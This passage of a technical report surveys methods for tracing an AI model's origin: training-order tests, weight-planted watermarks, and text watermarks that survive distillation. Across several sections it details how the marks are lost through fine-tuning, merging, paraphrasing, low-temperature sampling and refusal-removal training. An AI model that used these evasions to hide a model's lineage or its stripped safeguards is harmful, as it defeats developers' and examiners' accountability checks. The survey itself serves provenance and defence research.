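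Kuditipudi and colleagues tested more than 40 fine-tunes of Pythia and OLMo models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. All but six gave p-values of roughly 10⁻⁸ or lower. The test clearly failed on three of the six, with p-values between 0.03 and 0.64, and these three models had become much worse at predicting ordinary text. Someone could presumably evade the test by damaging a model this badly, but would be left with a poor model.

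Extensive further training weakened the signal but did not erase it. A version of Pythia-6.9B-deduped with twice as many training steps still matched the order of the first half of its training, with a p-value of about 10⁻⁶⁶. For one OLMo model trained on another 2.3 trillion tokens, the p-value fell below 10⁻⁴ only after the test had used 256 million tokens. Nikolić and colleagues expect their own test to miss very heavily modified models, because it works only if the parent remains the closest match.

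The training-order test is far more expensive to run through an API than the agreement test. A test on 8 million passages of eight tokens takes 56 million requests, compared with a few thousand for the agreement test, though Kuditipudi and colleagues estimated that it would cost only $179 at the May 2025 prices of GPT-4.1 mini. If a service returns text without probabilities, the developer can estimate them by checking how often the model produces the right next word. This method gave a p-value of 0.00016 for an unmodified OLMo model, using 3 million passages and one attempt at each.

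The test also requires the developer to have kept a record of the order of its training data, but the order need not be secret. The developer doesn't have to alter the model before release, as it would to plant a secret trigger prompt. But an outsider who wants to check the result needs the data and its order, and many developers won't publish their training data for commercial or copyright reasons. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest disclosing part of it, such as the relative order of the Wikipedia articles. A court would want to know that the developer had not made up the order after seeing the suspect model's answers, because a developer could fake a perfect match with any model by sorting the articles by the probabilities that model gives them. The developer could rule this out by publishing a dated hash of the order before the dispute.

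### When there is only text

An examiner may have only text, such as the posts of a social media account. The examiner then can't use the agreement test, because it requires choosing the prompts. Kuditipudi and colleagues tried two ways of applying the training order to text alone.

The test that needs less computation looks for short runs of words that the text shares with the training data, and checks whether matches are more common with data seen later in training. It needs a very large amount of text. With an unmodified Pythia model, the median p-value was 0.025 at 1.3 million tokens and 0.0003 at 19 million. After the model was trained further, for 10% as many steps as before, the median at 19 million tokens rose to 0.044. The test could perhaps help to estimate how much of a platform's text comes from one model, but it can't identify the model behind a single account.

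The second way needs much less text but more computing. The developer takes a copy of the model saved late in training and repeats the rest of the training several times with the data reshuffled. Text from the original model or a derivative should be more probable under the original than under the reshuffled versions. In experiments with a tiny model trained on children's stories, 320 tokens, or roughly 240 words, were enough for an approximate p-value below 0.001. With a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model and only two other versions to compare, 640 tokens gave a median p-value of 0.0014, though a quarter of the trials had p-values above 0.06.

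Fine-tuning the tiny model on 1% as many documents as it was originally trained on defeated this method. Removing a model's refusals usually takes far less training than that, so the method might still work on text from a model altered this way, but the experiments did not include one.

### Chat templates and hidden instructions

A service usually adds a chat template to the user's prompt, which marks where each message begins and ends, and often a system prompt with the operator's standing instructions. Given "Scholars carefully examined the fragile", a model without a template might continue with "manuscript", while a chat model might begin a reply with "It".

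Changes to prompt format or settings can make a test based on the next word little better than guessing. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) measured agreement rates on 56 public models of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, including Qwen3 and Llama 3.1. It reports the AUC, the probability that a related pair scores higher than an unrelated pair, which is 0.5 for guessing. The AUC was 0.988 with raw prompts but fell to 0.556 when each model received prompts in its recommended format, which for most of them meant a chat template. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the share of related pairs detected dropped from 82% to 19%. Changes to system prompts and other settings gave a similar AUC of 0.570.

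These figures are raw agreement rates, without the control models that Nikolić and colleagues use. A chat template probably lowers a suspect model's agreement with the controls too, so the template may affect the full test less.

Zhang and colleagues' method, Stemma, uses multiple-choice questions instead. It selects 40 questions to which the source model consistently gives a wrong answer that an unrelated model seldom chooses. It then checks whether the suspect makes the same mistakes, much as scholars trace manuscripts through inherited variants. The suspect answers each question four times with the options in different positions. In the recommended formats, Stemma reached an AUC of 0.967 and detected 88% of related pairs at a 1% false-positive rate. Its AUC was 0.995 in the trials with varied system prompts and settings. But the questions come from a public exam set, MMLU, and someone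 who knew this could train a model to answer them differently. Zhang and colleagues did not test this kind of evasion, and Nikolić and colleagues likewise assume that nobody is trying to defeat their test.

In the training-order test, a hidden system prompt would change the probabilities of the passages and probably weaken their correlation with the training order. It would not make an unrelated model's probabilities follow that order, so the test should still protect against false matches. It is unknown how much sensitivity the test would lose behind a real chat service.

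### Tests on current services

Recent audits of commercial services have mostly used simpler methods. In *Forty Questions*, Parikh (2026) asked 94 models for one-word answers to requests such as "Name a poet" and recorded how often each model gave each answer. Forty new answers were enough to identify the model correctly 92.5% of the time. A system prompt lowered accuracy by 6 to 16 percentage points.

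Parikh then spent $7.20 auditing 96 offerings of open models on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many hosting companies. All but four matched the advertised model. One of the four, sold as Llama 4 Maverick, was Google's Gemma 4.

This method finds the closest model on a list, which may not be the tested model's parent. Palmyra X5, which the company Writer sells as its own model, and Alibaba's Qwen3 235B were each other's closest match. Parikh points out that this shows only that the two answer alike. Writer has not named a base model for Palmyra X5, and the test had no control models to show how alike two independent models might be. Hidden instructions may also affect the answers, since the service bills 243 input tokens for a one-line question that counts as 12 with GPT-4o.

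An outsider may be unable to finish a test. Chen (2026), in *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage*, tried to recognise model families from the number of tokens that services billed for the same texts. The method correctly sorted all 12 pairs of models used to develop it. Of 12 new pairs, six were unusable because the services limited requests, refused them or left out the token counts. Among the other six, the method recognised only two of the four pairs from the same family. Such request limits would inconvenience an examiner who needs to send 3,000 prompts, but could easily stop one who needs to send 56 million.

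## Marks planted in the weights before release

A developer can plant a mark in a model's weights before release instead of relying on the traces that training leaves. The better marks can be detected in the model's ordinary output, so the developer can check for them in a 150-word passage found online, without access to the model that wrote it. But most designs work only if the developer keeps the unmarked original private. *OpenStamp* (Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi, 2026) notes that its mark can't protect a model whose original weights are already public, because anyone could subtract the original weights from the marked ones and recover the mark.

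### The green list, and why users can skip it

A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and a separate sampling program turns the scores into probabilities and draws the next token. The best-known text watermark, which Kirchenbauer and colleagues introduced in 2023, works inside the sampling program. For each token it draws, the program takes three steps.

1. It combines a secret key with the preceding token to select a seemingly random share γ of the vocabulary, called the green list.
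2. It adds a fixed amount δ to the score of every green token.
3. It draws the next token as usual.

With δ = 2, the odds of drawing a green token rise by a factor of about 7.4. This raises the green tokens' combined probability from 50% to 88%, but only from 1% to about 7% if the model was 99% sure of a token that isn't green, so the watermark seldom puts a strange word into a sentence.

The detector needs only the text and the key. It works out the green list at each position, counts the green tokens G among the T tokens of the text, and computes

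z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

Text written without the key should contain about γT green tokens, and z is the number of standard deviations by which the count exceeds that. If γ is 0.5, 200 tokens of unmarked text should include about 100 green ones, with a standard deviation of √50, or about 7.1. A text with 130 green tokens therefore has a z of 30/7.1, or about 4.2, which unmarked text would reach about once in 90,000 times. A 20-token text with the same proportion, 13 green tokens, has a z of only 1.3, which unmarked text would reach about one time in 11.

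Someone running an open model can skip the first two steps. *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues, 2025) therefore argues that the weights themselves have to produce the bias, so that ordinary sampling gives marked text.

### Secret prompts with fixed answers

To plant the simplest kind of mark, the developer fine-tunes the model to give a fixed, unlikely answer to each of a few secret prompts. This doesn't affect ordinary text. To test a suspect service, the developer sends it the prompts and counts the matching answers. Xu and colleagues developed an early version for language models in *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2024). Russinovich and Salem's successor, Chain & Hash, chooses the answers with a cryptographic hash, which makes it harder to invent a match afterwards.

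A few matches can be strong evidence. If an unrelated model had a 1% chance of giving each secret answer, and the chances were independent, it would match five or more of ten prompts about once in 40 million tests. This test also takes only ten requests, rather than the thousands or millions needed for the tests in the previous section.

*Language Model Fingerprinting Requires Rethinking Watermark Teachers* (Hwang, Nasery and colleagues, 2026) describes two weaknesses. An operator can easily notice and filter out odd-looking prompts and answers, and changes to the model or its settings can disturb an answer that has to match exactly. Testing a hostile service also shows its operator the prompts, so the developer may be able to use each one only a few times. Because the mark appears only in reply to those prompts, it can't help trace text found online.

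### Random changes to the weights

In GaussMark (Block, Rakhlin and Sekhari, 2025), the developer adds a small random number to each weight in a chosen set, usually one matrix in a late layer. The random numbers, ξ, come from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ and serve as the secret key.

To test a text y, the detector takes the unmarked model and calculates how a small increase in each chosen weight would change the log-probability of the text. This list of effects is the gradient, ∇ log p(y). The marked model's weights have moved in the direction ξ, so it tends to write text that a move in that direction makes more probable. The detector measures how well the two directions agree:

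ψ = ⟨ξ, ∇ log p(y)⟩ / (σ ‖∇ log p(y)‖)

The angle brackets denote multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results, and the double bars denote the length of the gradient. If the text has no connection with the key, ψ follows the standard normal distribution exactly, regardless of who or what wrote it. A threshold of 2.33 therefore gives a false-positive rate of 1%, and 3.72 gives 0.01%. These rates are averages over all the keys the developer might have drawn, so the rate for a particular key could be slightly higher or lower on a particular kind of text.

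A GaussMark watermark strong enough to detect reliably also makes the model worse. In *MarkTune*, Zhao, Wu and Block (2025) tested GaussMark on 200-token passages from the small model Qwen3-4B. It detected 78.8% of the passages at a 1% false-positive rate and 48.4% at 0.01%. The text's perplexity, which measures how hard it is for another model to predict, rose from 4.92 to 5.16. Stronger noise raised detection to 97.0% at the 1% rate, but it also raised perplexity to 5.79.

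*Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models* (Christ, Gunn and colleagues, 2024) presents an earlier scheme that gives each token in the vocabulary a small, random and permanent bonus or penalty. The detector adds up the bonuses and penalties of the tokens in a text. These adjustments sit in a separate component of the output layer that most current open models don't have, so a user can find and delete it. Because the favoured tokens are always the same, someone could also work them out by studying enough of the model's text.

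### Training the model to write marked text

A developer can also train the mark into the weights. The basic method trains a copy of the model to reproduce the probabilities that the green-list rule would have given. This works, but the copy learns the rule imperfectly, and researchers have developed three newer methods to improve on it.

MarkTune starts from a model with weak GaussMark noise. The model writes passages, and reinforcement learning rewards those with a high ψ and penalizes the model if it gets worse at predicting text written by people. Zhao and colleagues found that the more usual penalty, for drifting away from the original model, gave no improvement over GaussMark, since marking a model necessarily moves it away from the original. With the new penalty, detection on Qwen3-4B rose to 96.4% at a 1% false-positive rate and 80.0% at 0.01%, while perplexity was 5.04, lower than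 with GaussMark. Detection was much weaker on short passages, and at the 1% rate MarkTune caught only 41.4% of those with 50 tokens.

*OpenMarkX* (Xue, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents a platform for testing such marks and introduces a method called OpenMark. OpenMark uses a small neural network, rather than a fixed green-list rule, to select which tokens to favour. The network is trained together with the language model so that it produces a pattern the model can learn. The developer keeps the network as the detector.

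OpenMark is also designed to help the mark survive later fine-tuning. It generates text full of disfavoured tokens, estimates how training on that text would change the weights, and adjusts the model so that such a change would do little harm to the mark. On Llama-3-8B, it detected 92% of passages at a 1% false-positive rate, compared with 83% for the basic version. Perplexity was 4.2 with OpenMark, 4.9 with the basic version and 3.6 with no mark.

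*WoE Wrote It?* (te Lintelo, Wu and Picek, 2026) describes Watermarking of Experts, which applies only to mixture-of-experts models, in which a router picks a few parts, or "experts", to handle each token. A secret key selects three experts and a quarter of the vocabulary, and training changes only those experts to make the chosen tokens more likely. To test a text, the developer runs it through the marked model to find where the three experts are active, then compares the number of chosen tokens at those points with the number expected from the unmarked model.

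Across eight models, this method detected an average of 92.5% of 300-token passages at a nominal 1% false-positive rate. Perplexity rose by 14%, but scores on standard tests fell by only 0.4 percentage points. An attacker who knows the method doesn't know which experts carry the mark. In OLMoE, disabling all 104 candidate experts erased the mark but lowered test scores by 5.3 points and more than doubled perplexity.

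Unlike GaussMark and MarkTune, OpenMark and Watermarking of Experts have no exact formula for the false-positive rate, so the developer has to set the detection threshold by testing unmarked text. When te Lintelo and colleagues set the threshold for a 1% false-positive rate using only text from the unmarked OLMoE, the detector wrongly flagged 4.7% of human writing. They therefore tested four kinds of unmarked text and used the strictest threshold. The detector still flagged up to 5.5% of unmarked text from a model set to always choose its most probable token.

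### How well the marks survive changes to the model

Gloaguen and colleagues tested whether early marks in Llama-2-7B could still be detected after the changes users commonly make to open models. Later studies used similar tests for newer marks. The table gives the share of marked texts detected after each change. Merging means blending the marked model in equal parts with its unmarked original.

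| Mark and model | Tested by | False-positive rate | No change | Quantized | Pruned | Merged | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic trained green list, Llama-2-7B | Gloaguen and colleagues | 5% | 99% | 98–99% | 98–100% | 50% | 22% (2,500 steps, web text) |
| GaussMark, Llama-2-7B | Gloaguen and colleagues | 5% | 99% | 95–99% | 91–98% | 68% | 29% (2,500 steps, web text) |
| OpenMark, Llama-3-8B | Xue and colleagues | 5% | 99% | 93–98% | 96–99% | 57% | 37% (1,500 steps, mathematics) |
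| OpenMark, Llama-3-8B | Xue and colleagues | 1% | 92% | 77–91% | 84–92% | 28% | 17% (1,500 steps, mathematics) |
| MarkTune, Qwen3-4B | Zhao and colleagues | 1% | 96% | 75% | 84% | 58% | not comparable |
| Watermarking of Experts, OLMoE | te Lintelo and colleagues | 1% | 95% | 90–93% | not tested | not tested | 60% (1,000 steps, web text) |

The rows aren't a ranking, because the models, text lengths and fine-tuning methods differ. After merging, the same mark looks twice as durable at a 5% false-positive rate as at 1%, as the two OpenMark rows show.

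Most marks survive quantization and pruning well, because both techniques are designed to preserve the model's behaviour and the mark is part of that behaviour. MarkTune lost more than the others, falling from 96% to 75% when the weights were stored in 8 bits.

Merging is common, and it is harder for a mark to survive. *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues, 2026) reports that Hugging Face hosts more than 40,000 merged models. To make marks more durable, the researchers simulate merging during training. At every step, they blend the current model with the unmarked original in a random proportion, and train the current model so that the blend shows the mark. With one common merging technique, this raised detection at a 1% false-positive rate by 25 percentage points on average and by as much as 51, with little change in text quality.

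Fine-tuning damages these marks the most. When Scharff and colleagues fine-tuned their marked models on German or mathematics, detection fell from about 98% to between 15% and 25% on text in the fine-tuning domain, and to between 28% and 40% on other text. Zhao and colleagues added strong GaussMark noise to Qwen3-4B and then trained all its weights on ordinary web text for 1,000 steps. Detection fell from 97.0% to 72.6%, and perplexity improved from 5.79 to 5.37. This suggests that fine-tuning weakens the mark because the noise makes the model worse at predicting text, and training corrects that.

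None of these studies tested the much shorter training that usually removes a model's refusals. The closest evidence is from Gloaguen and colleagues, who fine-tuned marked models on mathematics for 500 steps using LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. They still detected the first two marks in the table in 97–99% of general text, at a 5% false-positive rate. Many models whose refusals have been removed would therefore probably keep a detectable mark.

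However, the mark may be hardest to detect in harmful text, where detection matters most. Bakshi and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama-2-7B model to follow instructions after marking it with OpenStamp, which writes its mark into the model's final layer. At a 1% false-positive rate, they detected the mark in 100% of the model's news text but only 69.9% of its answers to instructions. If someone removes a model's safeguards by training it on harmful questions and answers, the mark may likewise fade first from its harmful answers. An examiner could test news articles from the model instead, but this requires being able to query the model, and the examiner may have only a harmful text.

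### Weak marks that add up over many answers

Identifying the model behind a website is easier than identifying the source of a single text, because the examiner can ask for as many answers as the site allows. In October 2026, Hwang and colleagues showed that this lets a developer plant a much weaker mark.

Hwang and colleagues started from the method in *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks*, published earlier in 2026, which trains a green-list mark into a model's answers in one subject or language, such as French. To check a suspect model for the mark, the developer asks it questions in French and pools the answers. The original tests relied largely on tasks such as multiple-choice questions, and they suggested that the mark did little harm. But Hwang and colleagues found that a marked Llama-3.1-8B was much worse at writing stories in French. Perplexity rose from 4.63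 to 28.27, and another model's rating of the stories fell from 7.76 to 3.73 out of 10.

A weaker mark can work because z grows with the square root of the number of tokens. Suppose the green list covers 25% of the vocabulary and the mark raises the share of green tokens only to 27%. In one answer of 200 tokens, z would be about 0.7, which is no evidence of a mark. Over 100 such answers, it would be about 6.5. The detector has to count each repeated phrase only once, because otherwise each repetition would be treated as new evidence.

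Hwang and colleagues favour a green token only if its score is close to that of the model's top-scoring token. The mark may therefore change which of two similarly likely words the model picks, but it doesn't promote an unlikely one. Two versions of this mark raised the perplexity of French stories by only 2% and 4%. When they spread an equally strong mark over randomly chosen green tokens, the increases were 11% and 25%.

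The sparser of the two versions was undetectable in 256 tokens but crossed the threshold with more text. The main tests used 1,000 questions and required z to exceed 4, a false-positive rate of about 0.003%. They covered changes to sampling settings and system prompts, as well as quantization, pruning and further fine-tuning in French. With such a mark, a developer could identify a hosted model without much harm to honest users, but could not trace individual posts.

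### What the theory allows

Two theoretical results appear to conflict. In the first, Christ and colleagues prove that an attacker whose knowledge is limited in certain ways can't remove their mark without ruining the model. Roughly, such an attacker can't tell which changes to the weights would keep the model good and has to change them blindly, and enough random change to hide the mark also ruins the model.

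*Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) proves that no strong watermark is possible. A strong watermark is one that an attacker with limited computing power can't erase without seriously lowering the quality of the text. The proof assumes that the attacker can judge whether a text is still a good answer to the prompt. It also assumes that the attacker can make small random edits that often preserve quality and that, over many repetitions, can turn one good answer into almost any other. Without knowing the key or how the mark works, the attacker keeps making edits and rejects those that harm the text, until the result is close to a random good answer and has little trace of the original mark.

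The two results are compatible because they assume different attackers. The proof is still valid, but real attackers are closer to the second kind, because ordinary text is freely available and shows them what a good model should produce. Gloaguen and colleagues took a model carrying Christ and colleagues' mark and fine-tuned all its weights on web text. After 500 steps, detection had dropped from 98% to 24% at a 5% false-positive rate, and perplexity had fallen slightly, from 7.5 to 7.1.

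Rewriting text also removes marks in practice, though not always. After another model paraphrased texts marked with Watermarking of Experts, te Lintelo and colleagues detected the mark in 34.9% of those from OLMoE and 57.0% of those from DeepSeek-V2-Lite, at a nominal 1% false-positive rate. MarkTune's mark remained detectable in 85.2% of lightly paraphrased texts from Qwen3-4B and 25.4% of heavily paraphrased ones. The impossibility proof concerns marks in text, so rewriting a model's answers would not hide its ancestry from someone who can compare the weights directly.

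### A mark identifies the model, not what someone did to it

Nearly all planted marks only identify the model. If a mark survives modification intact, the detector gives the same result for the original model, a copy stripped of its safety training, and a copy that a hospital has fine-tuned on medical records. A more durable mark therefore provides less information about how the model has changed since its release.

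A faded mark isn't evidence that someone removed a model's safeguards. Fine-tuning on mathematics and merging with an unmarked model both weaken marks considerably, even when no one is trying to remove safeguards. Someone could also remove them with a small edit that leaves the mark almost unchanged.

Direct tamper evidence would require a mark that breaks only when someone removes the safety training. The mark would have to survive quantization, merging and harmless fine-tuning, which even marks designed to last don't reliably survive. It would also have to break after a change to the weights that may be much smaller than any of these.

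## How a text watermark passes to a model trained on the marked text

A company can copy a closed model without downloading it by buying access and training a student model on its answers. Comparing weights can't reveal this kind of copying. But the closed model's provider, unlike the developer of an open model, controls the sampling program, so customers can't switch off a watermark added there. A student trained on watermarked answers can pick up a faint version of the watermark, which the provider can then look for in the student's writing.

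Such copying can be extensive. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, obtained over 16 million exchanges with Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

### Choosing words with a secret key

The green-list watermark makes some words more likely than the model would have made them, which can lower the quality of the text. Keyed sampling avoids this by changing only the source of the random numbers that settle each choice. Sander, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *TextSeal*, build on a version called Gumbel-max. For each token, the program combines the secret key with the last few tokens to give every candidate token v a seemingly random number R_v between 0 and 1. It then picks the candidate with the largest value of

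R_v^(1/p_v)

where p_v is the probability the model gave to that token.

Suppose that after "The river was" the model gives "wide" a probability of 0.6 and "deep" a probability of 0.4. If the key assigns 0.5 to "wide" and 0.7 to "deep", their values are 0.5^(1/0.6), or about 0.32, and 0.7^(1/0.4), or about 0.41. The program writes "deep" because its value is higher. Averaged over all possible keys, the program writes each word with the probability the model gave it, so "wide" still appears 60% of the time.

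Someone with the key can recompute the numbers and check whether the chosen tokens tend to have high ones. The detector adds up −ln(1 − R) over all T tokens of the text. In unmarked text each term averages 1, so the total should be about T, with a standard deviation of √T. If every token of a marked text were an even choice between two candidates, each term would average 1.5. A text of 100 such tokens would score about 150, five standard deviations above the 100 expected without the mark. A token the model was certain of adds no evidence, because the program would have picked it whatever its number was.

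A drawback of Gumbel-max is that the same prompt and key always produce the same answer. TextSeal restores some variety by switching at random between two keys, using the second for 10% of tokens. SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024 and uses in its Gemini models, instead chooses each word through a knockout tournament among candidates, decided partly by keyed random scores.

Readers don't seem to notice the difference between marked and unmarked answers. When Sander and colleagues had people compare 6,000 pairs in five languages, 79% of the comparisons were ties, and people preferred the marked answer in 50.9% of the rest. Average scores on 12 standard tests barely changed, though programming scores fell by about two points, apparently because the marked model more often left out a line that its code needed.

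### Why the student inherits the pattern

The watermark leaves word probabilities unchanged only on average over all possible keys, but a provider uses one key or a few. If the program looks back one token, it assigns "deep" the same number every time that word follows "was". Across thousands of answers, words with high numbers after "was" therefore appear there slightly more often than the original model's probabilities would produce. A model trained to imitate the answers learns these small excesses.

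Researchers call watermarked text radioactive, a term from earlier work on images, because it leaves a trace in models trained on it. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (Sander et al., 2024) showed this effect in language models. Its test for a student model behind an API counts how often the student's text contains tokens the watermark key favours. The test scores a token only if the tokens just before it also occur in a collection of marked text from the teacher, because the student had little chance to learn the watermark's pattern after other tokens.

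The watermark is much harder for the student to learn when the program looks back over more tokens. With a three-token window, the key's numbers belong to a particular sequence such as "the river was". There are far more three-token sequences than single tokens, so each appears less often and the student has fewer chances to learn which tokens the key favours after it. But a provider has good reason to prefer the longer window, because the program reuses the same numbers when a sequence recurs within an answer, which can make the text repetitive. Three-token sequences seldom recur.

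### Testing a suspect's answers against decoy keys

*Watermark Basins* (Chang, Elsahar and colleagues, 2026), published by researchers at Meta in October, describes a more sensitive test called WM-Basin. The test examines how the suspect model's text would change another model's weights, rather than counting words. Thousands of slight preferences may each be too rare to count, but if they come from one key, they should push those weights in a common direction. The test has four stages.

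1. *Collect answers.* The provider has the teacher answer 512 questions with the real key in use, and repeats this with each of 999 decoy keys that it has never used for customers. It also puts about 1,900 different questions on the same subject to the suspect.
2. *Turn the text into directions.* A small model that has never seen marked text serves as a probe. For each answer, the examiner calculates the gradient, which is the change in the probe's weights that would make the answer more probable, as in GaussMark. Averaging these gives one direction for the suspect and one for each key, which the examiner compresses to 8,192 numbers.
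3. *Remove what ordinary models share.* All answers to mathematics questions push the probe in similar directions, whatever the key. The examiner finds the 100 main directions in answers from 43 unrelated models and subtracts them from every gradient.
4. *Rank the keys.* The examiner measures how closely the suspect's remaining direction matches each key's, using the cosine of the angle between them, and checks where the real key ranks.

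In symbols, the third stage replaces each gradient Δ with

Δ̃ = (I − UUᵀ)Δ

where the columns of U are the shared directions and I is the identity matrix. This step matters because some keys otherwise resemble almost any mathematics model. Without it, about one key in twenty matched 38% or more of the samples from unrelated models, at a nominal false-positive rate of 5%.

With M decoys, the p-value is

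p = (1 + number of decoys scoring at least as high as the real key) / (M + 1)

If the suspect model never learned from the marked text, the real key is equally likely to take any rank among the decoys, as in the test by Zhu and colleagues that ranks a model among its shuffled copies. With 999 decoys, the smallest possible p-value is (1 + 0)/1,000, or 0.001, which occurs when no decoy matches or beats the real key. If four decoys did, the p-value would be 0.005.

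Preparing one key takes about 27 minutes on a single graphics processor, so 1,000 keys take about 450 hours. The million keys needed for a p-value of one in a million would take one processor about 51 years. The provider can reuse the keys to test later suspect models on the same subject, and each model adds less than two hours.

As with GaussMark, the false-positive rate is an average over keys, while a provider may rely on one key for years. At a nominal rate of 5%, the typical key wrongly matched 4.3% of samples from unrelated models, but one key in ten matched 9.9% or more, and the worst matched about a quarter. Each key had only 129 samples, so some of this spread is due to chance, but chance alone would rarely push even the worst of the 1,000 keys above 13.5%. A provider would benefit from testing a key on unrelated models before adopting it.

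### How often the test catches a student

Chang and colleagues trained 1,200 student models of 24 designs, with 135 million to 8.2 billion parameters. Each student learned from about 1,900 solutions to math problems, which a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model wrote with a TextSeal watermark. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, WM-Basin detected 79% of students when the watermark used a one-token window and 45% when it used a three-token window. The 2024 detector detected 29% and 1.3%, respectively.

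In a smaller trial, Chang and colleagues adjusted the earlier detector to give more weight to words where the teacher had a real choice. Its detection rate rose from 28% to 60% with the one-token window but stayed at 2% with the three-token window, so WM-Basin's advantage is clearest with the longer window.

Most of the students that WM-Basin failed to detect had learned little mathematics. Chang and colleagues conclude that evading detection means giving up the ability that made distillation worthwhile. The results for Qwen3-8B-Base don't fit this conclusion well. Its students solved 87% of a set of school mathematics problems, but the test detected only 24% of these students in the three-token setting at the strictest threshold.

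Detection also depended on the teacher. With the same student design and a three-token window, WM-Basin detected all students of Llama-3.1-8B at a 0.1% false-positive rate, but only 30% of students of gpt-oss-120b, the largest teacher. When the original teacher used SynthID-Text, the scheme closest to those in commercial use, the test detected 78% of students with a three-token window and all of them with a one-token window.

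### When the examiner has the weights

Some companies accused of distillation, including DeepSeek, publish their models' weights, which allows a more powerful test. Sander and colleagues feed the marked answers used in training back into the student, note the word it ranks as most likely at each position, and check whether the key favours those words. They score each short sequence of tokens only once per answer, because the student might otherwise copy a favoured word from earlier in the text instead of producing one it learned in training.

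In a 3-billion-parameter student trained on 2,352 TextSeal-marked solutions, the test for the watermark gave a p-value of 3.7 × 10⁻¹¹⁰. Text marked with Gumbel-max and SynthID-Text also left clear traces. The watermark did not make the copying less effective, however, as the student's score on school mathematics problems rose from 64.5% to 79.9%, slightly more than with unmarked solutions.

This version of the test requires the text that the student trained on. A provider might have that text if it had identified suspicious accounts and kept its answers to them. Otherwise the examiner has to use new answers from the teacher, and the evidence may be much weaker.

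### Shaping the mark so that students learn it

Keyed sampling was designed for recognising text, and its transfer to students is a side effect. Xu, Kirchenbauer and colleagues (2026), in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, start from the green list and change which words it favours so that a student will learn the bias more readily. Because the provider doesn't know what student a rival will use, a small stand-in model estimates what the student would learn. The method adds to each token's score an amount proportional to

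q_v · (1[v is green] − L)

where q_v is the probability the stand-in gives to token v, the bracket is 1 for a green token and 0 for any other, and L is the total probability of all green tokens.

Suppose the stand-in gives "wide" a probability of 0.50, "deep" 0.49 and "turbid" 0.01, and that "wide" and "turbid" are green. L is then 0.51. "Wide" gets a boost of 0.50 × 0.49, or about 0.245, "deep" gets a penalty of about 0.25, and "turbid" gets a boost of about 0.005. The ordinary green list would raise "wide" and "turbid" equally, whereas the new method applies nearly all of its adjustment to words that the student is likely to use anyway.

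To test a student, the examiner measures the share g of green tokens it produces in n different contexts. With half the vocabulary green, the p-value is at most

exp(−2n(g − 0.5)²)

A green share of 51.5% over 10,000 contexts gives a p-value of about 0.011. On school mathematics problems, Xu and colleagues lowered the p-value from 0.09 with the ordinary green list to 0.01 with their new method, at the same teacher accuracy. The new method also improved on the green list in conversation and programming, including when the student's design differed from the stand-in's.

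Unlike keyed sampling, this method changes the teacher's word probabilities and can make its answers worse. At one strong setting, the teacher solved only 52% of the school problems. Xu and colleagues suggest that providers could mark only streams of requests that look like attempts at distillation. Other customers' answers would then not get worse, but accounts the provider hadn't noticed would also receive unmarked answers, and the trace in the student weakens as the marked share of its training data falls.

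### How a rival can lose the mark

Chang and colleagues also tested changes that a rival might make before, during or after distillation. The table gives the share of 3-billion-parameter students that WM-Basin detected at a 5% false-positive rate, so a result near 5% is no better than chance. Each group had 100 students, except those for rewriting (15 to 20) and reinforcement learning (10 to 20).

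| What the rival did | One-token window | Three-token window |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 100% | 100% |
| Collected answers at a low temperature (0.5) | 100% | 71% |
| Rewrote the answers lightly before training | 100% | 90% |
| Rewrote them moderately | 33% | 5% |
| Stored the student's weights in 8 bits | 100% | 100% |
| Deleted 10% of the student's weights | 100% | 99% |
| Continued with reinforcement learning | 100% | 100% |
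| Continued training on mathematics in eight languages | 33% | 21% |
| Continued training on programming and science | 3% | 6% |

The mark outlasted later reinforcement learning, but that training moved the weights at most about a tenth as far as the further training on worked solutions did. After training on the programming and science set, which contained only 1,900 examples, as many as the distillation itself, WM-Basin did no better than chance. These students also became slightly better at school mathematics, so the rival sacrificed no performance on that measure when the mark was lost.

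Chang and colleagues argue that the mark remains in the weights even when it can no longer be detected in the text. The white-box test still detected 92–99% of the students trained further on programming and science, at a 5% false-positive rate. But the test used the rival's training texts, and Chang and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that the result shows the student has memorized those texts, not that the watermark survives. On new prompts, the test's detection rate fell by 41 to 87 percentage points after further training. A provider would therefore need to have kept the answers the rival trained on.

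A rival can have a second model paraphrase the teacher's answers before the student sees them, paying only to run that model. Moderate paraphrasing defeated the test with the three-token window and mostly defeated it with the one-token window. Students trained on these paraphrases solved more than 77% of the school problems, compared with 68–69% for those trained on the original answers.

Lowering a model's sampling temperature makes it choose its most likely word more often, so the key affects fewer choices and the text carries less of the mark. At a temperature of 0.5 and a 0.1% false-positive rate, WM-Basin caught 99% of students with the one-token window but only 22% with the three-token window. Exact answers, such as computer code, leave little choice of wording at any temperature. The solutions in these experiments included long passages of reasoning, which can be worded in many ways.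 Many providers now hide such reasoning from customers, and the short answers that remain leave less room for a watermark.

With a three-token window and a 1% false-positive rate, WM-Basin did no better than chance when 10% or less of the training examples carried the mark, but it detected more than 90% of students once the share reached 75%. Detection also fell from 100% to 16% when the rival trained a much smaller set of added weights. A company that trains on text from several teachers might never use enough from any one of them for that teacher's mark to be detected.

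The examiner has to ask questions like those the student model was trained on. With a three-token window and a 1% false-positive rate, the test detected 83% of student models trained on mathematics when it used such questions, but only 10% when it used simpler school problems and 4% when it used programming questions. A negative result on one kind of question therefore does little to rule out that the student learned other abilities from marked text. With the one-token window, about 600,000 tokens were enough to detect every student. An examiner can collect that much text through an API, but it is far more than one social media account is likely to provide.

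### Claude's watermark and accusations of distillation

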